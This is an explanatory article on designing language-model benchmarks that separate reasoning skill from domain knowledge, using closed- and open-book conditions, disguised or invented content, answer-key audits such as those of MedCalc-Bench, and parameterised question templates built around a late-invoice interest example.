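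Code should help in a similar way, but only if a program can identify what to count. A short program can perfectly count the rows marked "paid" in a spreadsheet. If customers instead report payments by email in their own words, the model still has to read each email and decide whether it describes a payment. Evaluators should therefore report results with and without code, and say how easily a text search could find the matches.

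### Questions with limited background

Another approach is to write new questions that require little knowledge. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) requires no knowledge beyond secondary school. People wrote 365 original problems, and a language model helped expand them into 1,095 variants, which experts reviewed.

In one problem, five strangers stand in order of age, and fifteen clues describe their ages, clothes and home regions. Two of the strangers are 12, and the only adult is 35, which is 16 less than the combined ages of the other four. D is five years older than B. The solver must multiply all the possible ages of C. The clues allow C to be either 12 or 35, so the answer is 420. The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty lies in checking every arrangement.

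Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 26 models tested on Liu, An and colleagues' *General365*, with 62.8%. GPT-5 scored 58.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.6%. The models tended to do worst on problems that required finding the best strategy and on those with misleading information or rules that contradict common sense. In May 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 26 models, with Gemini 3 Pro in first place, so it doesn't show how current models would score. Half of the questions remain private to help detect whether models have trained on the public half.

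Liu, An and colleagues contrast these results with leading models' near-perfect scores in mathematics and physics, and conclude that reasoning ability depends heavily on the domain. The comparison doesn't establish this, because they removed problems that top models solved easily from their test. A mathematics test filtered the same way would also have produced lower scores. To compare domains fairly, an evaluator would have to select questions the same way in each, for example by matching how many people can solve them.

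The benchmark also controls for domain knowledge much better than it separates skills. Nearly 70% of the original problems have two or more labels, such as "complex constraints" and "branching and enumeration". A low score is therefore not due to missing professional knowledge, but it could have several other causes. Short questions about one operation, such as counting the days between two dates, would be more useful for the invoice task than hard puzzles.

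### Invented and altered rules

Limiting the background still leaves familiar words and facts in the question, but invented content removes them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues' artificial statutes define made-up words. In one example, a "cleight" is any baitisolist or roussiont, a baitisolist is any ballinated or caset, and a roussiont is any dicemercu or accodpoileare. A model can't have learned these words in training, and the program that generates the statute can also produce the correct answer to every question.

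Two settings, width (the number of alternatives in each definition) and depth (the number of levels of definitions), control the size of a statute. The example is two wide and two deep. Blair-Stanek and colleagues used statutes like this for look-up questions, such as where the section defines "roussiont". GPT-4 answered subsection (b) when the correct answer was (c), though the statute was only a few lines long.

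The same statutes can test rule application. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gave the model one fact and asked whether a particular subsection applied. In the example above, a model might be told that an object is a caset and asked whether it is a cleight. The answer is yes, by way of "baitisolist". GPT-3 struggled with such questions, although these statutes are much simpler than many real ones. The statutes only define terms, so they can't show how well a model handles duties, deadlines or exceptions.

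A made-up word could be hard to read if its letters are random, and a plausible one might be a real word. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning about general rules that have exceptions, generates its words with a statistical model of which letters tend to follow one another. It gives some words fixed endings so that they look like nouns or adjectives, then filters out real English words, repeated letters and unpronounceable strings of consonants.

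When a test alters a familiar rule, the model has to ignore what it remembers as well as follow the text. In *Untangle the KNOT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave models documents that contradicted well-known facts. Llama 2 chat models and versions of GPT-3.5 were good at finding the altered fact in the text but much worse at reasoning from it, for example when working out which league a footballer plays in if the document lists him at a different club.

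That drop reflects knowledge as well as reasoning, because the document names the player's new club but not the club's league, which the model has to recall. A better test of reasoning would supply both facts.

For the invoice, an altered convention could treat every full month as 28 days and the year as 336 days, but this would be useless as a test with these dates. The period from 1 March to 15 April would have 28 + 14 = 42 days, and 42 ÷ 336 is 0.125, the same fraction as 45 ÷ 360. The interest would be 120.00 euros under both conventions, so a model that ignored the new convention and used the euro money market's would still get the right answer.

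Counting each full month as 25 days and the year as 300 works better. The period then has 25 + 14 = 39 days, and the interest is 960 × 39 ÷ 300 = 124.80 euros, which differs from the results under all three real conventions. An answer of 120.00 or 118.36 would suggest that the model had reverted to a memorized rule. Writers of altered rules should also compute the answers under the familiar rules and discard any item where the altered and familiar answers match.

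### Disguised languages

An evaluator can disguise an existing problem instead of inventing a new one. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar from these examples and translate new phrases. Pupils need no training in linguistics, but a language model may already know the language.

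The researchers replaced the letters of each language according to a consistent scheme, with up to six schemes per problem. Simply shuffling the alphabet could hide patterns that solvers need. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, and *-suz* after o or u. A scheme that separated e from i could make the problem much harder or even impossible. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each problem, and the rules for this one keep such vowels in their pairs. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that solvers could still use the same steps.

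On a scale from 0 to 1, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. The best score on the disguised problems was 0.48, by GPT-5. That score fell to 0.29 when the researchers counted only the worst result among the versions of each problem.

### Does disguise make the text harder to read?

The drop of about 11 points may reflect models' reliance on their knowledge of the languages, but the strange spellings could also make a problem harder for someone who had never seen the language. To estimate this effect, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. People given the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower.

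On the same six problems, the average model lost 8.6 points, but reasoning models lost only 5.8, almost the same as people. Reading difficulty alone could therefore explain the whole drop for reasoning models on easy problems. If it lowered scores by the same amount on the full set, it would account for about half of the best models' 11-point drop. Nobody tested people on the harder problems, so the true share could be larger or smaller.

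Other results are hard to explain by reading difficulty alone. Among the harder problems, scores dropped more for languages with more speakers, which models have probably seen more often in training. The scores on a Japanese and a Finnish problem each fell by 59 points. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it simply translated an English sentence into Welsh.

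Memorised competition answers probably aren't the main cause either, because the drop was similar to the main benchmark's on five problems from 2025 that the organisers hadn't yet published online. Together, these results suggest that prior knowledge of the languages raises the original scores, but they aren't enough to estimate precisely by how much.

Models may also have a reading problem that people don't, because they process text in tokens based on common letter sequences, and a disguised word may break into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tried putting a dash between all the letters, or making each letter a separate token, but neither change helped Aya-23-35B. That model scored below 9% even on the original problems, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) cites evidence that models do better on such puzzles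 when the text marks the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words. Separating every letter doesn't show where those boundaries are.

Majmudar and Filatova also show why evaluators should check that a question is really self-contained. They deleted one example from each of 53 puzzles from the same competition, choosing the example that the most questions seemed to depend on. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, they removed the only phrase that contained *hoti*, the word for "is". They told three frontier models to decline any question that lacked the necessary information. The models rarely declined and often gave the correct answer anyway.

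Some of those answers may have been legitimate. Majmudar and Filatova treated any word that appeared in only one example as essential, but a solver can sometimes infer a missing form from related words. The method is still useful for checking other tests. An evaluator can delete the passage that contains each answer and run the questions again. If the model still answers correctly more often than chance, it must have another source, such as memory or a clue elsewhere in the text.

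### The same question in different words

For simple operations, the evaluator can keep the text readable and change only the vocabulary. The following three questions do this with the invoice example. They all require the same day count, which is 45.

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Everyday | A reader kept a library book from 1 March 2026 to 15 April 2026. Count calendar days, including the first date but not the last. How many days did the loan last? |
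| Finance | Interest accrued on an overdue invoice from 1 March 2026 to 15 April 2026. Count calendar days, including the first date but not the last. How many days did the accrual period last? |
| Invented | A plenner drusted a sorvic from 1 March 2026 to 15 April 2026. Count calendar days, including the first date but not the last. How many days did the drusting last? |

The everyday and finance versions are a matched pair with the same dates, the same instructions and nearly the same length, so any consistent difference in accuracy should come from the vocabulary. Both versions need their second sentence, because without it a model could reasonably count 46 days by including both dates. In the finance version, it could also answer 44 by assuming 30-day months, and the question would again depend on knowledge of conventions.

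A single pair proves little, so the evaluator needs many pairs with different dates. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs. It gets both versions right in 170 pairs and both wrong in 12. In 14 pairs it gets only the everyday version right, and in 4 only the finance version. Its accuracy is then 92% with everyday wording and 87% with finance wording. Only the 18 pairs with different results contribute to the gap. If b and c are the two kinds of mismatch and n is the number of pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error for the gap is:

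margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With b = 14, c = 4 and n = 200, the gap is 5 percentage points and the margin of error is about 4.1, so the model probably counts worse when the question uses finance vocabulary. If the accuracies were the same but came from two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the margin would be about 6 points and the result would be inconclusive.

Neither version requires knowledge of day-count conventions, so a lack of that knowledge would not explain this gap. The finance words may have led the model to apply a convention despite the instructions. This is likely if many of its wrong answers match the count under 30-day months. If most are off by one, the model is probably mishandling the first or last date. The version with invented words helps separate the effect of finance vocabulary from that of unfamiliar words in general. A model that does well with "drusted"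 but badly with "accrued" is reacting to the finance terms, while one that does badly with both may have trouble with any unusual wording.

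## How much of the difficulty comes from domain knowledge?

An evaluator can measure the effect of missing knowledge by asking each question twice, once without the rule or formula it requires (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book). The documents, correct answers and scoring rules stay the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the added rule or formula.

In the invoice example, the contract says that interest accrues as it does on the euro money market. The open-book prompt adds that this market counts actual days and divides by 360. If a model answers 50% of such items correctly closed-book and 80% open-book, supplying the rule raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The remaining failures have other causes, such as a misread date, an arithmetic error or a mistake in the answer key.

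The two prompts should differ only in whether they include the rule. If the open-book prompt also tells the model to list its inputs or check its units, some of the gain may come from those instructions. Replacing the rule with a worked example causes a similar problem, because the example also shows the model how to apply the rule.

### Adding a calculator

A second switch gives the model a calculator or lets it run code. Testing all four combinations on the same items is called a crossed design. Suppose one model gets these invented results:

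| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 50% | 60% |
| Open-book | 80% | 95% |

Adding the rule first raises the score from 50 to 80, and adding the calculator then raises it to 95. An evaluator using this order will credit 30 points to the rule and 15 to the calculator. Adding the calculator first raises the score from 50 to 60, and adding the rule then raises it to 95, so the evaluator will credit 10 points to the calculator and 35 to the rule. Both orders account for the full gain of 45 points, and neither is more correct. Averaging them gives 32.5 points for the rule and 12.5 for the calculator. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

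The order matters because a correct answer requires both the right formula and correct arithmetic, so an aid for one doesn't help when the model gets the other wrong. Suppose that recalling the rule, calculating and everything else succeed or fail independently. With both aids, only "everything else" can fail, so it succeeds 95% of the time. Dividing each single-aid score by 95% gives success rates of 80 ÷ 95 = 84% for calculating and 60 ÷ 95 = 63% for recalling the rule. The predicted score with neither aid is 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.63, or about 50%, which matches the table. A score well above that would suggest that the same items tend to cause both kinds of failure.

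The choice of tool also matters, because Python supplies arithmetic while a ready-made medical calculator supplies the formula as well. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review, describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which such calculators cut the share of wrong answers by GPT-based systems from 64% to 4.8%. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the improvement came from the formulas and how much from the arithmetic.

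### MedCalc-Bench

Medicine offers the most detailed evidence. MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical calculations by Khandekar and colleagues, covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website doctors use to calculate formulas and risk scores. Of these, 36 are equations and 19 are scores that add up points for the criteria a patient meets. Each item has a patient note, about 530 words long on average, and a question asking for one value.

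A question might require calculating a patient's HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in someone with chest pain. The model needs the scoring criteria, such as two points for a patient over 65 and one point for a patient between 45 and 64. It also has to find the relevant facts in the note and add up the points. Depending on the calculator, a question requires between 1 and 31 facts.

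The original study tested eight models with three kinds of prompt. The two strongest models had these overall scores:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning after a worked example | 50.9% | 39.5% |

The worked example used the same calculator as the question, so it revealed the formula or scoring rule. It raised GPT-4's score from 28% to 53% on diagnostic criteria, but only from 71% to 78% on physical measurements. GPT-4 probably already knew most of the formulas for physical measurements.

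With the worked example, the share of GPT-4's answers that failed because of missing knowledge fell from 35% to 20%, while the share that failed because of a calculation error rose from 8% to 16%. The researchers recorded only the earliest error in each answer, so a calculation error was counted only when the formula and values were right. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the example made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic.

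### Errors in the answer key

Some of the apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract values from the notes, then used programs to calculate the answers. Medical professionals checked the values, but Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 answers were wrong or impossible to work out from the note. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein. In another, the question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

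To find such errors, the researchers had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the original. The copies reached sufficient agreement on 887 items. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their answers matched the new answer in 74% of cases and the original in 20%.

In February 2026, four frontier models with web search and code scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. The corrected answers may still contain mistakes that all five copies of Gemini made, and the 887 items exclude those on which the copies disagreed, which are probably harder.

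Errors in the answer key can also distort a comparison between closed-book and open-book scores. If the benchmark's creators misread a patient note, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong in both conditions. If they used a faulty formula, a model that remembers the right one fails closed-book but may pass open-book by copying the faulty formula from the prompt. The gain then looks like evidence that the model lacked medical knowledge.

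### The open-book audit

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the code for all 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later version of MedCalc-Bench with 1,100 test items, and found over 20 errors. For example, a misspelled variable name in one widely used score meant that patients with liver disease never received the points for it.

He then added each calculator's specification, including its formula or scoring rules, to the prompt. He tested two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

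| Model | Items | Without the formula | With the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

To estimate the highest possible score, Krohn-Grimberghe took GLM-4.6V's best run, which answered 902 items correctly with extra instructions. He gave the 198 failures to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and other tools, and it solved 140 of them. Together, the two models solved 94.7% of the items. Counting the 19 items with apparent benchmark errors and the 10 ambiguous ones as correct raises this to 97.4%. The audit didn't test whether GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved the other 902 items, but the estimated ceiling of 95 to 97% assumes that it would.

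From these results, he attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting values from the notes. He concludes that the benchmark mainly tests memory and arithmetic, and hardly tests clinical reasoning.

### Does the three-part split hold up?

The formulas clearly made a large difference, but the evidence for the exact split is much weaker. Both GLM models had access to Python in the baseline condition, and they ran in different software. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used Python for some of its baseline answers, which would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7. Its gain of about 30 points may therefore reflect how much the formula helps a model that can already calculate with Python. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points, so the same method would put its recall at about 50 points.

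The estimate for arithmetic comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2-Thinking when all of them had the formula. But GPT-5.2-Thinking may also have been better at reading patient notes. The audit found that many of GLM-4.6V's remaining errors were in extraction, and a common mistake was taking a value from the wrong hospital visit. So some of the points assigned to arithmetic probably belong to extraction.

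The baseline prompt asked for reasoning and an answer. The open-book prompt added the formula, but it also told the model to list each value with its unit and to use standard units, which could have reduced extraction errors. Adding more detailed guidance raised GLM-4.6V's score by only 0.5 points, which Krohn-Grimberghe takes as evidence that the formula accounts for nearly all of the gain. The comparison can't establish this, because the open-book prompt already contained some guidance.

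Some calculators also have several valid versions, such as the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function. Supplying the formula shows the model which version the answer key uses. A doctor who knew both equations might choose the one the answer key doesn't use, so this part of the gain comes from clarifying an ambiguous question rather than supplying missing medical knowledge.

To separate the parts properly, an evaluator would run one model in all four conditions, with the same instructions and output format. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *From Scores to Steps*. They built a system that looks up the formula and writes Python code, then removed one aid at a time. On 940 items from a cleaned version of the benchmark, the system scored 64.7% with both aids, 53.1% without Python and 25.6% without the formula.

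The 64.7% matches GPT-4o-mini's overall score in the main comparison, so this was probably the model. GPT-4o-mini's score with ordinary step-by-step prompting, about 31%, gives a rough figure for the missing condition:

| | No Python | Python |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | about 31% | 25.6% |
| Formula | 53.1% | 64.7% |

On these figures, the formula adds about 22 points without Python and 39 with it. Python adds about 12 points with the formula but lowers the score by 5 without it. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be added gives about 31 points for the formula and 3 for Python. The ordinary prompt differed from the system's prompts in other ways, which may explain the 5-point drop. The scoring also required every step to be correct, so a model got no credit for reaching the right answer with the wrong formula. The formula's average is close to the audit's 30 points, but the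 models and scoring are so different that the match means little.

### Newer models and larger tests

In the more recent *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators. They ran the programs with the correct patient values, so failures could not come from misreading the note or from a slip in mental arithmetic. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules, they gave the correct answer for 74.5% of the 1,100 items. When it could use rules from the web and correct its programs against eight training examples per calculator, the figure rose to 94.9%.

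So even GPT-5.5, a strong 2026 model, seems to have been missing or misusing some of the rules. The size of the gap is uncertain because the training examples could also have taught the model the benchmark's conventions for rounding and dates, and the experiment didn't test the two kinds of help separately.

When a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the values from the notes, the complete system scored 86.7%. Zhong and colleagues compare this with 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python in a separate evaluation. They don't mention supplied formulas when describing that evaluation. If Claude had none, missing formulas could explain at most 14 points of its failures, far less than the 30 points in the audit. The share of difficulty that comes from recall therefore depends on the model and can shrink quickly as models improve.

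The complete system still gave 146 wrong answers. In 80 of these, it had extracted at least one value incorrectly, and in the other 66 the error was in the program. The system gave one patient a HEART score of 4 instead of 5 because the model didn't infer high cholesterol from a note saying that he took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Avoiding this extraction error required medical knowledge beyond the scoring rule. An open-book gain measures only the value of the knowledge in the supplied text, so it can understate how much domain knowledge a task requires.

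*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Chinese-language test with 709 calculation tasks. A related program generates new cases and has a setting for how often the prompt includes the rule. For a proper comparison, the evaluator would use the program to create one set of cases and run each case both with and without the rule. Including the rule in a random half of the cases would also work but would require more cases for the same precision.

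### Having a rule and applying it

The medical questions ask for a particular score or measurement, which identifies the formula the model needs. Other professional tasks require a model to choose among many rules and combine them. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 95 real rules and 816 problems in three areas: baggage fees at American Airlines, trades and contracts in the National Basketball Association (NBA), and US income tax. Every prompt included the rules for its area, which could run to 20,000 tokens, so the model didn't have to remember them.

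The problems have three levels of difficulty. Higher levels add more bags, more teams and players, or more tax forms. Without a worked example, the models answered these shares of the problems correctly:

| Area and level | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, level 1 | 2% | 54% |
| Airline, level 3 | 0% | 21% |
| NBA, level 1 | 40% | 44% |
| NBA, level 3 | 24% | 24% |
| Tax, level 1 | 42% | 72% |
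| Tax, level 3 | 0% | 19% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores don't measure what current models can do. But they show that a model can fail even when it is given every rule, and the errors show how it fails.

Some models overlooked a rule, such as the airline's policy of charging only the higher of a bag's overweight and oversize fees. For a bag with fees of $200 and $30, one model added them and charged $230. Others confused similar rules. NBA teams with room under the salary cap use a different exception to sign players than teams above the cap do, and one model applied the wrong exception. Models also made arithmetic errors, such as calculating 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56 instead of $35,074.56.

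Zhou, Hua and colleagues also found that on the easiest tax problems, GPT-4o used all the necessary rules and applied 96.5% of them correctly, but got only 42% of the final answers right. As in counting, small error rates add up. If a tax return required 25 rules and a model had a 96.5% chance of applying each one correctly, it would get the whole return right only about 41% of the time.

Letting the models write Python helped, but most of GPT-4o's failures on the easiest airline problems remained even when a computer did the arithmetic. Its score rose from 32% to 44%, with a worked example provided in both cases. Adding the worked example had made a bigger difference, raising the score from 2% to 32%, although the prompt already contained all the rules. This means the model had mainly lacked an understanding of how to combine them.

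Irrelevant rules made the task harder. When the researchers added tax forms that contained only zeros, the models' scores fell sharply. Adding the same amount of meaningless text had little effect, so length wasn't the main cause. An open-book test that supplies a whole rulebook is therefore harder than one that supplies only the relevant rule, and evaluators should say which they used.

RuleArena has no closed-book condition, so it can't show how much the rules helped. An evaluator can measure both recall and application by using three prompts for the same item, as in the invoice example:

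| Added to the invoice and contract | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall the euro money market's convention, apply it, count and calculate |
| A page describing several conventions and where each is customary | Find the right convention on the page, apply it, count and calculate |
| An instruction to count actual days and divide by 360 | Count and calculate |

If adding the page raises the score, the model probably lacked the knowledge. If adding the direct instruction raises it further, the model had trouble selecting or applying the rule. An open-book condition alone can't show whether a model has trouble choosing the convention or miscounts the days.

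### Should models work from memory?

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that medical evaluations should give models formulas and tools by default, because doctors use calculators and don't memorise complicated scores. Forgetting a formula doesn't make a doctor incompetent, but taking the wrong laboratory value from a patient's chart is a serious failure. He also proposes scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer.

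Looking up a medical formula is also easy. When Wang, Xia and colleagues searched a collection of 785 formulas, the right one was always among the first two results. If a hospital's system can do this reliably, a test of the model's memory is a poor predictor of how well the whole system will work.

The case for testing memory is stronger in law, where it may not be obvious what to look up. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models were poor at retrieving the Chinese statutes relevant to a case. Ordinary search matches similar wording, but finding the right statute often requires legal reasoning about the facts. Old and current versions of a law also appear together online, and a model that lacks knowledge of the law may not detect that it has retrieved the wrong version.

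The models' recall was also unreliable. Given the text of a provision, the best of ten models identified the correct article only 58.8% of the time. Models that did better on this test also tended to do better at analysing 254 cases from China's Supreme People's Court, with a correlation of 0.61. With only ten models, the true relationship could be anything from almost none to very strong, and models that are stronger overall tend to do better at both tasks anyway. Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best recall of articles but came seventh in the case analysis. Xu and colleagues conclude that legal knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, and don't argue that models should memorise every law.

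The right test condition depends on how people will use the model. If the documents will always state the rule, the open-book score is the better guide. The closed-book score is better when customers will ask a chatbot about late interest without supplying documents. If the model will be able to search for rules itself, the evaluator should give it the same search tool during the test and record whether it looked for the rule.

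## How is a parameterised question template written and checked?

A parameterised question template is a pattern from which a program generates many versions, or variants, of one question. The evaluator writes the pattern, and the program fills in the names, amounts and dates and computes the correct answer to each variant. Templates can supply the hundreds of items that separate scores require, and fresh numbers make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published answer. But a mistake in a template can recur in every variant, so a template needs more checking than a single question.

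### The parts of a template

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) presents 290 question templates for finance. In one, the question is how much tax a company paid in cash during a year. This can differ from the tax expense in its accounts, because the company may still owe some of the tax when the year ends. The table shows the template's five parts, with the values printed in *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models handle variants of the same problem.

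| Part | In the tax template |
|---|---|
| Wording with slots | [Company] reports a tax expense of [expense]. It owed [start] in tax at the start of the year and [end] at the end. How much tax did it pay in cash? |
| Permitted values | Expense: $25,000 to $50,000 in steps of $5,000. Start: $5,000 to $10,000, and end: $8,000 to $16,000, both in steps of $100 |
| Constraint | The end value is at least as large as the start value |
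| Program | Change = end − start. Cash paid = expense − change |
| Scoring rule | Correct if within 5% of the program's answer |

If a company's tax expense is $40,000 and the tax it owes rises from $8,000 to $11,000, it owes $3,000 more than before, so it has paid $37,000. The program records the $3,000 increase as well as the final answer, so an evaluator can check each step of a model's solution.

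Constraints stop a template from generating questions that make no sense. In an example from a medical licensing exam in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013), a patient has a lump that may be a hernia, and the candidate has to choose the next step. The slots are the patient's age and sex, the lump's location and onset, the pain, the examination findings and the white blood cell count. Their values could combine in 16,384 ways, but many combinations would make no medical sense, such as a painless lump that is also tender and red. The constraints tie the onset, pain, findings and blood count to one of four types of hernia, which leaves 256 questions (8 ages × 2 sexes × 4 locations × 4 types).

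### Structural and surface parameters

Templates come from automatic item generation, a branch of educational and psychological testing. Computer-based exams need large stocks of questions because candidates may remember them and pass them on. Gierl and Lai cite estimates that each question costs $1,500 to $2,500 to develop, and that a 40-question adaptive exam held twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Writing 2,000 questions one at a time would therefore cost $3 million to $5 million.

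The field's main distinction comes from the psychologist Sidney Irvine, who called the features that change a question's difficulty "radicals" and those that don't "incidentals" in *Item generation for test development* (Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002). *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives the example of a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular digits are incidentals, as long as the test avoids easy numbers such as 222.

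In a template for testing models, radicals correspond to structural parameters and incidentals to surface parameters. In the invoice task, the number of other invoices in the file is a structural parameter, and the customer's name is a surface parameter.

The evaluator has to test whether a surface parameter leaves difficulty unchanged. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report that even experienced experts may misjudge what makes a question hard, and that questions differing only in surface parameters sometimes differ in difficulty. The invoice amount probably affects difficulty, because 12,347.61 euros is harder to multiply than 12,000. Allowing only multiples of 100 keeps the difficulty of the arithmetic more even.

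The evidence from language models is mixed. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, a set of 150 engineering templates, reworded 275 questions without changing the numbers, and none of 11 models scored significantly differently. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the combinations of names and numbers that were hardest for models, and accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with randomly chosen variants. They tested older models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

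Some parameters change the solution method. In one EngTrace template, the task is to find how long a set of pumps will run before the system fails. If three pumps are in series, the system stops when the first one fails, so the solver adds the three failure rates. If two pumps are in parallel, the system runs until both have failed, so the solver adds the expected time to the first failure and the expected remaining life of the other pump. In 92 of the 150 templates, the chosen values change the steps like this. An evaluator should treat such a parameter as structural and report results separately for each setting. Otherwise, a model that can solve only the series version will appear unreliable at a single skill.

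### The invoice as a template

The following pseudocode turns the late invoice into a template. A distractor is an extra invoice that the question doesn't ask about.

```
SURFACE PARAMETERS
  supplier, customer  two different names from a list
  number              an invoice number
  amount              5,000 to 50,000 euros, in steps of 100
  rate                6, 7, 8, 9 or 10% a year
  due                 a date in 2026
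  paid                a date 30 to 180 days after due

STRUCTURAL PARAMETERS
  convention          actual/360, actual/365 or 30/360
  wording             convention named only, or explained
  distractors         0, 1 or 4 other invoices

DOCUMENTS
  contract            the rate and the convention; interest runs
                      from the due date up to, but not including,
                      the payment date
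  invoice             number, amount, issue date (30 days before
                      due) and due date
  other invoices      different numbers, amounts and due dates
  bank statement      customer paid all invoices on the paid date

QUESTION
  How much interest does {customer} owe {supplier} on invoice
  {number}? Answer in euros, to the cent.

SOLUTION
  days     = count_days(due, paid, convention)
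  fraction = days / days_in_year(convention)
  answer   = round(amount * rate * fraction, 2)

MISTAKES: recompute the answer with
  each of the other two conventions
  one day too many, and one day too few
  the issue date instead of the due date
  the amount, the due date, or both, from each distractor

CONSTRAINTS
  due and paid fall on days 1 to 27 of a month
  every distractor is due before the paid date
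  the answer and all the mistakes differ from one another
  by at least 0.05 euros; otherwise draw new values

SCORING RULE
  correct if within 0.01 euros of the answer
```

The wording parameter switches between a closed-book question, which only names the convention, and an open-book one, which explains it.

The last constraint requires every listed mistake to produce a different answer. The original invoice, due on 1 March and paid on 15 April, fails this test. Its correct answer under actual/360 is 120.00 euros. A model that counts one day too few gets 960 × 44 ÷ 360 = 117.33 euros, and so does a model that counts correctly but wrongly uses 30-day months. A grader therefore can't tell from the answer whether the mistake was in a general skill (counting days) or in domain knowledge (which day-count convention applies).

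Payment on 13 May would be even worse, because three different mistakes would all give 192.00 euros. The correct count is 73 days, which gives 194.67 euros. Dividing by 365 instead of 360 gives 73 ÷ 365 = 0.2 of a year. Missing one day or using 30-day months gives 72 days, and 72 ÷ 360 is also 0.2.

Payment on 15 June meets the constraint. Suppose the file also contains an invoice for 12,500 euros, due on 16 March. The correct answer is 960 × 106 ÷ 360 = 282.67 euros, and each of the eight listed mistakes gives a different amount. The constraint rules out most short delays, because actual days and 30-day months give nearly the same count for them. If short delays are common in the real work, the evaluator should test them with separate items, even though errors on those items will be harder to trace to a cause.

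### How close must the answer be?

A careful constraint is useless if the scoring rule accepts wrong answers. The table shows which wrong answers to the 15 June variant would be marked correct under three tolerances, or permitted margins of error.

| Mistake | Answer in euros | Error | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 0.2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by 365 | 278.79 | 1.4% | accepted | rejected | rejected |
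| Using 30-day months | 277.33 | 1.9% | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Counting one day too many | 285.33 | 0.9% | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Taking the amount from the other invoice | 294.44 | 4.2% | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Starting from the issue date | 362.67 | 28.3% | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The original invoice has the same problem, since its answers under the three conventions differ by less than 3%. Choosing other amounts or dates wouldn't help, because dividing by 365 instead of 360 always lowers the result by 1.4%.

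FinChain uses a 5% tolerance. Xie and colleagues chose it partly because auditors generally treat an error below 5% of a figure such as a company's earnings as too small to matter to a reader of the accounts. They also compared several tolerances on 100 model responses, and their score for reasoning steps correlated best with experts' ratings at 5% (0.64, against 0.60 at 1%).

Neither reason justifies 5% for a test of domain knowledge. Materiality concerns whether an error would mislead a reader of a company's accounts, while the test has to show whether the model used the right rule. The difference between correlations of 0.64 and 0.60 is also small for 100 responses, and it concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

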